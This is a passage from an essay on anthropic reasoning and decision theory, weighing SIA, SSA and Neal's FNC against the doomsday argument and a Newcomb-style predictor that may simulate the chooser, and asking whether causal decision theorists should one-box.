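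SIA cancels this effect exactly, because it makes the larger total 1,000 times more likely before SSA makes it less likely by the same factor. Narrow SSA also avoids the argument, since its reference class excludes people born in other centuries. But narrow SSA led the causal reasoner to choose badly in the predictor's game. If she widens the class to include all humans in order to choose better there, she must also expect extinction.

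Neal considers the doomsday argument absurd, mainly because its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class. His own rule, FNC, doesn't support the argument, because the people who may live in later centuries won't remember this one, so their number doesn't affect the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists. But when Neal uses FNC to estimate how common intelligent life is, the fact that we have seen no extraterrestrials makes him somewhat pessimistic about our future. He regards this pessimism as milder than the doomsday argument's, and as based on an observation.

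Bostrom instead rejects SIA because of the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. According to Neal, he also warns that stopping the doomsday argument doesn't justify a principle that has unacceptable results elsewhere. By that standard, a principle's success with the predictor shouldn't excuse its failures in cosmology.

### Suppose two-boxing is right

More basically, a causal decision theorist who thinks two-boxing is right in Nozick's original problem has no reason to prefer a rule for assigning credences just because it makes people take one box. If the rule led everyone to reject CDT's advice in an ordinary case, she would count that against it.

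Her opponents can point to other losses. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book against CDT. She can dismiss these losses as she dismisses the missing million, but then she must concede that causal reasoners sometimes voluntarily pay for nothing.

She still needs a principle despite the objection. If the predictor simulates her, the $499,500 that Cooper and colleagues calculate as the advantage of one-boxing is a causal gain. Two-boxing requires an assumption too, because at Newcomb's stakes it is right only if her credence that she is the simulation is below 1/1001. That credence is a judgement about who she is, which CDT doesn't supply.

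The reply shows only that she needs some credence, which need not be SIA's. Suppose she has concluded on other grounds that narrow SSA is correct, and she faces the predictor who has a 1 per cent chance of running 1,000 simulations. She takes both boxes, and her choice is consistent with CDT, although a policy of one-boxing is worth $9,000 more in advance. To change her mind, a thirder would have to show that her credence is mistaken, with something like Neal's companions or Ackermans's dreams. The $9,000 she forgoes can't be part of that argument.
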